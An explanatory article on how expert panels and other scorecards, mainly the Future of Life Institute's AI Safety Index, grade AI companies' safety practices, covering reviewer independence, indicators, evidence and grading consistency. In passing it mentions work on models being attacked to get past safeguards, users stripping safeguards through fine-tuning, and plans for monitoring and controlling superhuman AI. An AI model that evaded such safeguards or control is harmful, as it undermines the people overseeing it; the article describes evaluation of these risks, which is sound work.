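# How Expert Panels Grade AI Developers' Safety Practices, and How Far the Reviewers Agree

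## What are AI safety scorecards, and who publishes them?

An AI safety scorecard is a published set of grades or scores comparing how AI companies handle the risks of the systems they build. The best known is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published four times since December 2024. For the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies, and none received higher than a C+. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the website AI Lab Watch, also publish ratings. A group of academics runs an index of how much AI companies disclose.

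Safety scorecards grade companies, while other projects test individual models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, measures what it would cost an attacker to get each of four leading models to help reliably with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The startup Gray Swan runs models through 17 benchmarks of bad behaviour, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A few such benchmark results feed into FLI's grades, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the grades as "not certifications of how safely individual models perform in production". A company could train a model that resists every known attack and still score badly because it has no whistleblowing policy and lets nobody outside check its work.

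### What the grades cover

"Safety practices" here means roughly four things: testing, written safety policy, internal governance and public disclosure.

Testing is the most concrete safety practice. Before releasing a model, a company can check whether the model can assist with cyberattacks or replicate itself without human help. It can also run controlled trials to measure how much the model increases a person's ability to do real harm, or give independent experts access to look for problems the company missed.

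A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many developers promised to write one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), found that twelve had done so and that six others had made the same promise but published nothing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, compared such policies and found that their shared elements included conditions for halting development, timetables for testing and arrangements for oversight. Under California's SB 53, a company can now face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues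 add that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation.

Governance covers a company's legal structure, especially whether anything enforceable puts safety ahead of profit, and its treatment of employees who raise concerns. Disclosure covers the instructions the company gives its deployed models, its reporting of serious incidents to governments, and its public position on proposed safety laws.

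FLI sorts its evidence about each company into indicators and groups the indicators into domains. An indicator is one defined item of evidence, such as whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy. Each domain receives one grade. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10).

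Two of those domains go beyond the four practices above. Current Harms covers outcomes: benchmark results, privacy, the company's record of incidents and, since 2026, its military work. Existential Safety covers preparation for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this subject, but says it belongs in the scorecard because prominent researchers consider it urgent. A reader who thinks such systems are far off will give that grade less weight than the institute does.

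### The FLI index

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) AI Safety Index, announced on 11 December 2024 (Hardin, *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures*, 2024), covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. FLI has added one company in each edition since: DeepSeek in Summer 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025), Alibaba Cloud in the Winter 2025 edition announced that December (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025), and the French company Mistral in 2026.

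| Edition | Published | Companies | Indicators | Highest overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 December 2024 | 6 | 42 | C (Anthropic, 2.13) |
| Summer 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 7 | 33 | C+ (Anthropic, 2.64) |
| Winter 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 8 | 35 | C+ (Anthropic, 2.67) |
| Summer 2026 | July 2026 | 9 | 37 | C+ (Anthropic, 2.66) |

The numbers beside the letters come from the GPA scale, the American convention for averaging school marks. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing, with steps in between for plus and minus: a B+ is 3.3 and an A- is 3.7. FLI also allows an A+, worth 4.3. Each reviewer gives a company a letter for each domain he or she grades, and FLI averages the results into an overall score. In Summer 2026 the scores were these:

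| Company | Overall score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

An overall score hides a lot of variation between domains. Anthropic's 2.66 combines a B+ for Information Sharing with a D+ for Existential Safety, and that D+, which OpenAI also received, is the highest grade any company got in the domain. The gaps between companies' overall scores are also uneven. Google DeepMind scored 0.69 higher than Meta, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differ by only 0.01. Whether the panel's judgment is precise enough to justify two decimal places depends on how far the reviewers differed from one another, and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential.

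### The other scorecards

SaferAI's ratings are narrower and more detailed. Its researchers read only the safety frameworks and score each one from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. In the results Stelling and colleagues published, Anthropic came first with 34%, the enterprise AI company Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes an older version of SaferAI's ratings, which had a top score of 5.

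AI Lab Watch assesses more than a company's safety framework, and it also reports scores as percentages. For example, Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. He last updated the site on 15 September 2025, so the scores don't reflect anything the companies have done since.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford, is related to these scorecards, but its researchers score how much a company tells the public about its main models, including their training data, the computing power used to build them and their use after release. A company that candidly described careless practices could in principle score well. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, because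 the researchers changed the indicators and added companies between those years.

These publishers have settled on three quite different ways of grading:

- FLI hands the evidence to an outside panel and asks for judgment. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator should count within a domain.
- SaferAI's own staff grade with a rubric, meaning written criteria that state what earns each score. A framework that "partially" addresses a criterion gets 25% for it, and one that addresses it "moderately" gets 50%. The transparency index is closer to this model, since its own researchers score companies on set indicators.
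- AI Lab Watch rests on the judgment of a single author.

A panel adds expertise that the publisher lacks, and it means the publisher doesn't do the grading itself. However, seven reviewers may each weigh the same evidence differently. A rubric leaves less room for such differences, but SaferAI chooses the criteria, sets their weights and applies them itself, so any slant in the criteria affects the scores. Its scores look steadier than a panel's because there is no second opinion to compare them with, but this is no reason to think they are steadier.

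The scorecards are also not fully separate from one another. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, and much of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI, and its own reviewers do only the scoring. For its Existential Safety domain, it draws on AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research. If FLI and SaferAI both rate a company's framework poorly, their findings are therefore not fully independent.

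### Why outsiders grade, and who reads the result

A company that spends time and money on safety may fall behind one that does not, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) warns of a "race to the bottom" in which profit wins out over safety. Public grades are meant to counter this competitive pressure by hurting the reputation of companies that do little about safety.

Stelling and colleagues also argue that when one company commits to a measure, its rivals find it harder to call that measure impractical. The SaferAI team calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had already published on each criterion. Most of the companies could therefore improve a great deal without inventing new measures. The team also acknowledges that companies may write strong commitments mainly for the sake of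 their reputation.

In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord that may lead to another kind of outside check. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, under the accord an external party should assess each company's safety practices and report to a committee of its board. An assessor the company appoints might see internal records, whereas FLI's reviewers work mainly from public documents, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered in 2026.

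The best-documented users of the grades are journalists. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, a typical example, gave the top three grades from the Summer 2026 edition, named the three companies that failed, and led with the reviewers' complaint that leading developers had weakened earlier promises to pause development. Fortune (2025) covered the previous edition in much the same way, focusing on the Ds and Fs for existential safety. Axios also gave two reasons for caution. FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises developers who release their models openly and leave customers to build in the safety controls they need.

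There is less evidence that anyone outside the press uses the scorecards. Stelling and colleagues name regulators, investors and civil society groups as audiences, and an investor could use the scores to judge exposure to AI-related risk, but this does not show that a legislator or a fund has acted on a grade. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and he pointed out that more than half of them now take part. He has an interest in the survey being seen as influential, and the trend in participation is flatter than his remark suggests. According to FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025), five companies also answered the survey for the Winter 2025 edition, when only eight were asked.

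### Reliability and validity

A grade's reliability is easy to confuse with its validity. Reliability is whether different graders would give the same result, and validity is whether the result tracks what it is supposed to measure. If two examiners watch the same learner take a driving test and only one would pass her, the test has a reliability problem. A test that consists entirely of parallel parking could have a validity problem even if every examiner agreed about every learner, because the people who pass may crash as often as those who fail.

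A safety scorecard is reliable if other competent reviewers, given the same evidence, would have produced much the same grades. There are reasons to doubt the reliability of both main scorecards. The Future of Life Institute admits to an "inherent tension" between letting experts weigh the indicators as they see fit and keeping the panel consistent. Stelling and colleagues use written criteria, but say that reasonable evaluators could still disagree about whether a given passage satisfies one of them, since the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always sharp.

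A scorecard is valid if companies that handle their risks better get better grades. The problem is mostly with the evidence, because companies decide what to publish. A low grade may reflect weak practice, or good practice that the company says little about. Grades can also be too high. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. A scorer who read only the framework would have given xAI credit for the promise.

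Reliability is easier to check than validity. It takes only a second set of reviewers, or a look at how much the first set disagreed. Testing validity directly would require an independent measure of how safe each company is, and anyone who had one would have little need for the grades. Reliability also limits validity, because a grade that depends heavily on the reviewer cannot carry much information about the company. But close agreement would not show that the grades are valid, since seven people who read the same file and share the same worries could give nearly identical grades and all be wrong.

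## Who sits on the review panel, and how independent is it?

Eleven people have graded companies for the AI Safety Index since 2024. Four of them, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell, have sat on every panel, together filling 16 of the 28 seats.

| Reviewer | Affiliation when last on the panel | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | University of Montreal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
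| Tegan Maharaj | HEC Montréal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sneha Revanur | Encode | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Jessica Newman | UC Berkeley | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | yes | – | – | – |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Carnegie Mellon | yes | – | – | – |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | – | yes | yes | – |
| Sharon Li | University of Wisconsin-Madison | – | – | yes | yes |
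| Yi Zeng | Renmin University of China | – | – | yes | yes |
| Robert Trager | University of Oxford | – | – | – | yes |

Most of the reviewers are academics who work on machine learning or AI governance. Bengio has won the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and is the only reviewer whose biography lists no university post.

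Bengio and Kasirzadeh left after the 2024 edition, and Hadfield-Menell joined. Li and Zeng joined for Winter 2025, and nobody left. In 2026 Trager joined, while Hadfield-Menell and Newman left. The Future of Life Institute thanks Trager in its 2026 report and calls the panel "largely unchanged", but doesn't mention the two departures. This omission matters to anyone comparing editions, because a stricter or more lenient newcomer can change a company's grade even if its practices stay the same.

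### How FLI chooses reviewers

For the 2024 edition, the Future of Life Institute sought volunteer reviewers from academia rather than industry to reduce potential conflicts of interest. It also describes the 2026 reviewers as volunteers, which suggests that it did not pay them. Since Summer 2025, the institute has stated a stronger rule, which is to select panel members for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest".

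In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute began to stress geographic diversity as well. All the academics on the first two panels held their main posts in North America. The panel has become more varied, with Zeng in Beijing and Trager in Oxford. However, no 2026 biography lists a post in the European Union, where Mistral is based.

FLI does not explain what it counts as a conflict of interest, and its descriptions of its method include no rule barring reviewers from grading companies they have ties to. Each edition introduces the panel with short biographies but no declarations of interest, so readers have to trust that the reviewers have no conflicts.

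The biographies are a poor substitute for declarations of interest because their details change between editions. Until the end of 2025, Krueger's listed an affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell directs. The 2026 version from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) omits this and adds that he was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. His three earlier biographies didn't mention that job. The omission was probably harmless, but FLI used a test from the UK institute as an indicator in Summer 2025, when Krueger was on the panel. It is also unclear whether his Berkeley affiliation has ended or FLI cut it for space.

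### Ties to the graded companies

No reviewer's biography lists a current job at a graded company. The clearest documented tie is Kasirzadeh's past position as a visiting faculty researcher at Google, which she held before she joined the 2024 panel that graded Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute disclosed this, and its rule that year favoured academics without excluding people who had spent time in industry. Trager "regularly advises government and industry leaders", according to his biography, but it names no companies, so readers can't tell whether he advises any of the nine that were graded.

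A professor can also depend on a company for research grants, computing power or early access to models. Short biographies would not normally mention these, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence about whether a professor has such ties.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks companies for more detail about their outside evaluators than it publishes about its own reviewers. In its 2026 survey, FLI asked each company to describe its relationship with every external evaluator of its models, including financial ties, governance ties and material commercial dependency. In the same report, it treats Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's payments to testers as a limit on the testers' independence, and faults other companies for disclosing too little about whether their testers are free to publish.

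The panel could meet this standard with a disclosure of about a page, which would not reveal any individual grade. Each reviewer could list any recent money from a graded company or from FLI, any advisory role or financial stake, and any campaigning for a law or pledge that the indicators cover. FLI could add which domains each person graded and whether anyone recused themselves.

### FLI's role as organiser

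Only the reviewers assign grades, but FLI does nearly everything else. It chooses the companies, the indicators and the reviewers, gathers the evidence, writes the grading sheets, and summarises the findings for the public.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also campaigns. Its home page lists the index among recent projects such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration, above the slogan "Fighting for a human future". FLI also makes grants, and it is unclear from the panel biographies whether any reviewer has received one. When the Summer 2025 grades came out, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said they showed that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and called for legally binding safety standards. He may well be right, but FLI also decides what the reviewers grade.

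FLI chose to include Existential Safety as a domain and to give all six domains equal weight in the overall score. Anthropic's D+ in that domain is worth about 1.3. Its other five domains average about 2.9, so without Existential Safety its overall grade would be a B- instead of a C+. The widely reported finding that no company did better than a C+ therefore depends partly on a decision FLI made before any reviewer saw the evidence.

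FLI also decides how to present the reviewers' comments. A key finding in its 2026 report is that reviewers flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging risk, and FLI names six companies that have sought such work. Later in the report, FLI explains that reviewers "weighed this explicitly only for Anthropic". Both statements can be true, since a reviewer can notice a trend without grading anyone on it. But a journalist who read only the key findings would get the wrong idea of how much military work affected the grades.

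### The two indicators that involve FLI itself

Two of the ten indicators under Information Sharing concern FLI's own activities. One is whether a company answered FLI's survey. The other is whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

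The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued that letter. It says so in its Winter 2025 report, where it first used the letter as an indicator, within weeks of the letter's release. The connection is harder to spot in the 2026 grading sheets. There, FLI defines the statement as an open letter endorsed by a broad coalition, without mentioning its own role. It refers to "the FLI's superintelligence statement" only five pages later, in an entry about Z.ai.

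The survey indicator is defensible because a company that answers 35 questions about whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of its models discloses information that FLI then publishes. In FLI's December 2025 press release, Cumming called the companies' participation "a win for transparency". But a company that put the same facts on its own website would get no credit under this indicator. FLI also has a stake in the response rate. In NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Tegmark complained that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response to the survey.

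The statement is harder to defend as a measure of information sharing. FLI reasons that a signature publicly commits a company to restraint. That is true, but it makes the signature evidence of a policy position, and a company could oppose a ban and still be entirely open about its risks.

Neither indicator can change the overall scores much. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on both would add 0.8 points to the domain score and 0.13 to the overall score. That is too small to close the overall gap between Meta and Google DeepMind, but it is larger than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Even in this case the effect is uncertain, because reviewers may ignore any indicator and both companies received a D for the domain.

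Krueger has a similar connection because he initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, according to his 2026 biography. The grading sheets list the leaders who signed that statement, as evidence of how openly companies discuss extreme risks. FLI does not say whether Krueger graded the domain that includes this evidence.

### Ties between reviewers

In 2024, five of the seven reviewers worked in Montreal or Berkeley. Bengio founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal where Krueger and Maharaj are core members, and Newman and Russell were at Berkeley. By Summer 2026, newer appointments had reduced the number from those two places to three of seven (Krueger, Maharaj and Russell).

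Reviewers who share an institution are more likely to have read the same papers and picked up the same assumptions, even if they don't coordinate their grades. The grading sheets also make reviewers less independent, because if FLI misreports a company's policy, every reviewer who relies on the sheet will start from the same error.

The wider field is small as well. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) list a writing group of eleven in their work for the International AI Safety Report. It includes Newman, an FLI reviewer that year; Malcolm Murray of SaferAI; and Nestor Maslej, a co-author of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. So people connected with three supposedly separate scorecards were writing about AI risk together. This is normal in a young field, but it adds to the overlap between the scorecards.

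### SaferAI and G42

SaferAI has no outside panel, so the same questions apply to its staff. Stelling and colleagues disclose a direct conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, write its safety framework. They then gave that framework the third-highest score of the twelve.

G42's score may be high because its advisers knew what the rubric rewards and recommended those things, which would improve the framework if the rubric is good. But generous scoring could produce the same result, and readers can't tell the two apart. The disclosure lets readers set aside G42's rank and still use the other eleven scores.

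FLI asserts that its panel has no conflicts of interest but does not demonstrate it. If true, this would make the panel preferable to a scorer with a known conflict. SaferAI's conflict involving G42 at least does not affect FLI's grades through the evidence SaferAI supplies, because G42 is not one of the nine companies graded.

### Reviewers who worry about AI

Several reviewers have made their views clear. In a comment that FLI published with the 2026 grades, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Axios reported that Russell gave dire warnings about AI at a UN conference the day before the release. Revanur runs an advocacy organisation. Li's and Trager's biographies describe their areas of expertise but not their views. A strong comment is not necessarily a sign of bias, because it may reflect what the reviewer found in the evidence.

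A panel without views would also be hard to find. Anyone who knows enough to judge a company's tests for biological weapons risk has probably formed an opinion about how serious that risk is. The other large group with this knowledge works for the companies, which is a much worse conflict of interest.

A panel worried about AI can still rank companies fairly. If reviewers are equally hard on everyone, all the grades fall and the order stays the same. Removing Existential Safety, the domain where prior beliefs about AI should matter most, would improve Anthropic's letter grade but leave the top four companies in the same order. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the ranking of the leading companies than the C+ given to the best of them.

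This defence is weaker where an indicator rewards agreement with the reviewers' concerns. One Information Sharing indicator assesses how often, specifically and prominently a company's leaders talk about catastrophic outcomes. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, has said that such warnings are often "distraction tactics". If he sincerely believes this, his candour counts against his company on this indicator. FLI could find out how much this matters by adding one or two reviewers who doubt catastrophic risk and checking whether the companies' ranking changes.

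Different reviewers would probably not have changed Mistral's result much. It received a D- in Information Sharing and an F in the other five domains, including Risk Assessment and Governance and Accountability. Mistral's complaint about open models is an objection to the indicators, which FLI chooses, so replacing the reviewers would not address it.

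## What evidence do the reviewers see, and how are the indicators defined?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathers evidence for its reviewers, so they do not have to investigate the companies themselves. For the Summer 2026 edition, FLI compiled a file of about 85 pages on the nine companies and sent it to the panel on 3 June 2026, along with the companies' survey answers. FLI later published the file as an appendix to its report.

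### How FLI gathers the evidence

FLI first chooses the indicators. In 2026 it kept all 35 from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military work. It then picks the companies, mainly from Arena's public leaderboard of AI models, including at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when FLI chose the companies in April, but FLI kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in research towards superintelligence.

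Most of the evidence comes from desk research. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reads system cards (the technical documents released with models), research papers, policies, blog posts and interviews with company leaders. It prefers companies' own documents to press coverage, but uses investigative journalism for practices that companies have not disclosed. FLI admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also leaves out subjects on which companies publish almost nothing, such as their spending to protect models from theft, so a company with very poor security of this kind would lose no marks for it.

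To fill some of the gaps, FLI emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions on 20 April. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, and most of the others cover outside testing, the internal use of new models, and safety teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time xAI had not answered.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places in the overall ranking, but answering may not have raised their grades, since a company that takes safety seriously is probably also more willing to fill in a survey about it. Answering can even hurt a company. When OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after its staff were already using the new model widely, the Future of Life Institute made this one of its main criticisms. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind on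 the same point read "Not specified".

FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, the day it sent out the sheets. The published report also discusses later events, including a 10 June article about whether the US military used Anthropic's model in a strike on an Iranian school. The sheets already covered that allegation, but the grades may not reflect everything in the report.

### The six domains

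| Domain | Indicators | What FLI looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, how thoroughly testers draw those capabilities out, trials with human subjects, outside review, outside testing, bug bounties |
| Current Harms | 9 | Four sets of benchmark scores, protection against users removing safeguards, watermarking, privacy, safety incidents, military work |
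| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's framework identifies risks, sets thresholds, reduces risks and assigns responsibility |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for superhuman AI, monitoring of models used internally, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, and the openness, quality and track record of whistleblowing arrangements |
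| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions and behaviour rules for models, five voluntary commitments, incident reporting, openness about extreme risks, lobbying |

For each indicator, the reviewers get a definition, a paragraph on why it matters and an entry for each company. Many indicators also come with extracts from relevant laws. The Future of Life Institute describes the indicators as "a collection of facts about the companies", but some require far more judgment from the reviewer than others. Four are benchmark scores, and about five record whether a company signed or submitted something. The remaining 28 or so require some interpretation.

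### A yes-or-no indicator: watermarking

Reviewers have little to argue about on the simplest indicators, such as whether a company has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The indicator for watermarking, which means marking AI output so that people can identify it later, is slightly more complex. FLI asks whether a company marks text and images in its actual products, how reliable the detection is, and whether the public can use the detector.

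Google DeepMind gets a "Yes" for both text and images. Its SynthID system leaves a hidden pattern in the choice of words and in the image itself, though only approved journalists, media professionals and researchers can use the detector. OpenAI gets a "No" for both. It developed a method for text but worried that people could get around it and that it would stigmatise non-native English speakers. For images it attaches metadata, a removable label stored in the file. Reviewers can easily see which company does more, but they must still decide how much Google's restricted detector matters.

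DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also get a "Yes", on weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cites a Chinese national standard that requires companies to label AI-generated content, and says the government enforces it, but cites no check that any of the three complies. The standard requires visible labels and metadata, while a mark hidden in the content itself is optional. FLI gave these three companies a "Yes" because they are legally required to add labels, even though it wrote "No watermarking" for another company that does attach metadata.

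### A benchmark score: HELM Safety

HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests of how a model handles harmful requests, attempts to trick it, and questions that invite discrimination. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Other AI models judge the answers on four of the tests. On the fifth, a test of social bias called BBQ, the model's answer must exactly match the correct one.

| Test | Alibaba Cloud | Google DeepMind |
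|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (resisting attempts to bypass safeguards) | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| AnthropicRedTeam (resisting hostile questioning) | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| XSTest (balancing helpfulness and harmlessness) | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Average on the grading sheet | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The sheet gives Google DeepMind an average of 0.87, which leaves out its score of zero on BBQ. With BBQ included, as it is for every other company with scores, the average would be 0.70. FLI doesn't explain the omission, though there may be a good reason for it. Exact matching gives no marks for a correct answer in the wrong format, and a score of exactly zero looks more like a technical fault than bias. The omission puts Google DeepMind level with xAI instead of just above Mistral, which came last.

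Among the other benchmarks, Alibaba Cloud leads on HELM Safety, Z.ai on a second Stanford benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and Anthropic on the remaining two. One of those two is a collection from the Center for AI Safety that includes a virology test. The Future of Life Institute defines the test's score as the rate at which models refuse hazardous questions, but counts lower numbers as better. Mistral's score of 100 therefore seems to mean that its model refused none of the questions, though a reviewer who relied on the definition would think it had refused them all.

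FLI also tells readers to treat benchmark performance as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture". These tests miss much of the harm that people have blamed on chatbots, such as suicides and psychosis, and FLI says that relying on them and on documented incidents probably understates the true harm. Alibaba Cloud received a C- for Current Harms despite its excellent HELM score, below Google DeepMind's C.

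The sheets don't always describe the same version of a company's model either. For xAI, the benchmark scores are for Grok 4.3, while the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from the system card for Grok 4.1.

### A broad judgment: existential safety strategy

For this indicator, reviewers must decide whether a company has a credible and detailed plan for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Under FLI's definition, companies should have research plans that are "highly likely to solve" the problem of controlling such systems, and clear criteria for halting development. They should also have protocols to stop insiders from using the technology to seize political power, and a plan for sharing its benefits if it causes mass unemployment. It is reasonable to doubt that any company could meet this standard today, because controlling superhuman AI is still an unsolved research problem.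 This is partly why grades in this domain are low.

Anthropic's entry opens with the finding that the company has no explicit strategy for controlling such AI. FLI then notes that in 2026 Anthropic published a framework that defines the risk of losing control of a model and sorts it into levels, but also dropped an earlier promise to pause development on its own if its safety measures fell behind. Before grading, the reviewers also read FLI's opinion that Anthropic has "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race".

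The panel's finding that the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy" closely matches FLI's wording in the Anthropic entry. The reviewers may have read the evidence and agreed, but we can't tell from the published comments whether they would have reached the same view without seeing that wording.

Reviewers criticised Z.ai for "complete passivity" in leaving the matter to the Chinese government. Anthropic got a D+ for the domain and Z.ai got an F. Both grades also depend on three other indicators, including published safety research, where Anthropic has a much longer record.

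### The grading scale

FLI states that the sheets contained grading scales, and the published appendix does include them. The sheets for Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Safety Frameworks each end with a form where the reviewer enters a grade for every company, with space for comments and a one-line description of each letter from A to F. In shortened form, two of the scales are:

| Grade | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks |
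|---|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive testing with strong independent review | Comprehensive framework with clear thresholds and strong accountability |
| B | Robust testing with limited outside review | Robust framework with minor gaps |
| C | Partial testing with little outside input | Basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance |
| D | Fragmented testing with no outside review | Vague framework with poorly defined governance |
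| F | No credible testing | No credible framework |

This means a second panel could grade the same evidence on the same scale and see whether it arrives at similar letter grades.

Reviewers would still have plenty of room to disagree, because each description combines several conditions, and a company can meet some for a B and others for a C. Reviewers complained that companies' thresholds are rarely quantitative, which points towards a C for Safety Frameworks, yet Anthropic's framework is detailed in other ways and got a B-. The full descriptions for Risk Assessment also mention how well the company controls serious harms, although none of the six indicators in that domain measures this.

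The reviewers also don't always follow the scale literally. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, so all four should apparently get an F. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and the Future of Life Institute explains that reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

### Missing evidence

FLI's description of its method includes no general rule for what reviewers should do when a company has disclosed nothing. In practice, nondisclosure can help or hurt a company, depending on the indicator.

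Disclosing nothing helps a company on the indicator about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Users can exploit fine-tuning to strip out a model's safeguards. If a company doesn't say whether outsiders can fine-tune or download its best model, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) assumes that they can't. Disclosing nothing hurts a company in Risk Assessment, where most of the entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned" or something similar, and all three got an F. FLI acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

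The sheets list all four sets of benchmark scores for Meta's current model, Muse Spark, as "Not available", without giving a reason. Meta's D- for Current Harms must therefore rest mainly on the other five indicators, which include a jury's $375 million penalty over child safety. FLI doesn't say whether reviewers should ignore the missing scores or hold them against Meta.

The reviewers visibly split on whistleblowing. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against employees. Both reactions are reasonable, because a lack of reported cases could mean that a company treats its critics well, that employees are too afraid to speak, or that journalists haven't looked.

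The clean record seems to have done little to help the three companies' grades. All three got an F for Governance and Accountability, while Alibaba Cloud, which has a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower, got a D-.

### Chinese companies and Chinese law

American companies tend to make voluntary safety promises, while Chinese companies face more state regulation. The Future of Life Institute therefore gives reviewers notes on Chinese regulation, in general and for each domain. The notes cover binding national laws, local laws, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance.

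Reviewers unfamiliar with China could easily misread some of these. A "voluntary" technical standard may be close to compulsory, because regulators use it to judge whether a company has obeyed a binding law. Fines under the national rules can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Local AI laws mostly promote the industry, and companies that ignore them mainly risk losing subsidies.

The notes don't specify how much credit reviewers should give a company for obeying the law. Giving full credit would reward a company simply for being based in a strict country, while giving none would score a company that follows an enforceable rule below one that makes a promise it can later withdraw. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened such promises, in their case pledges to pause development.

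FLI is not fully consistent about this. It says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It doesn't say anything similar about American companies, although California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The 2026 sheets do quote the relevant American state laws and the EU code beside many indicators, but FLI stresses that these are for context and don't set grading thresholds.

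The notes also can't help where Chinese law requires little. According to the Risk Assessment sheet, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the risks from the most advanced models. A Chinese company could obey every binding national rule without testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons. An F in that domain is harsh on a company that has done everything its government requires, but it's hard to see how else to grade one that shows no evidence of testing.

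### What companies can correct or contest

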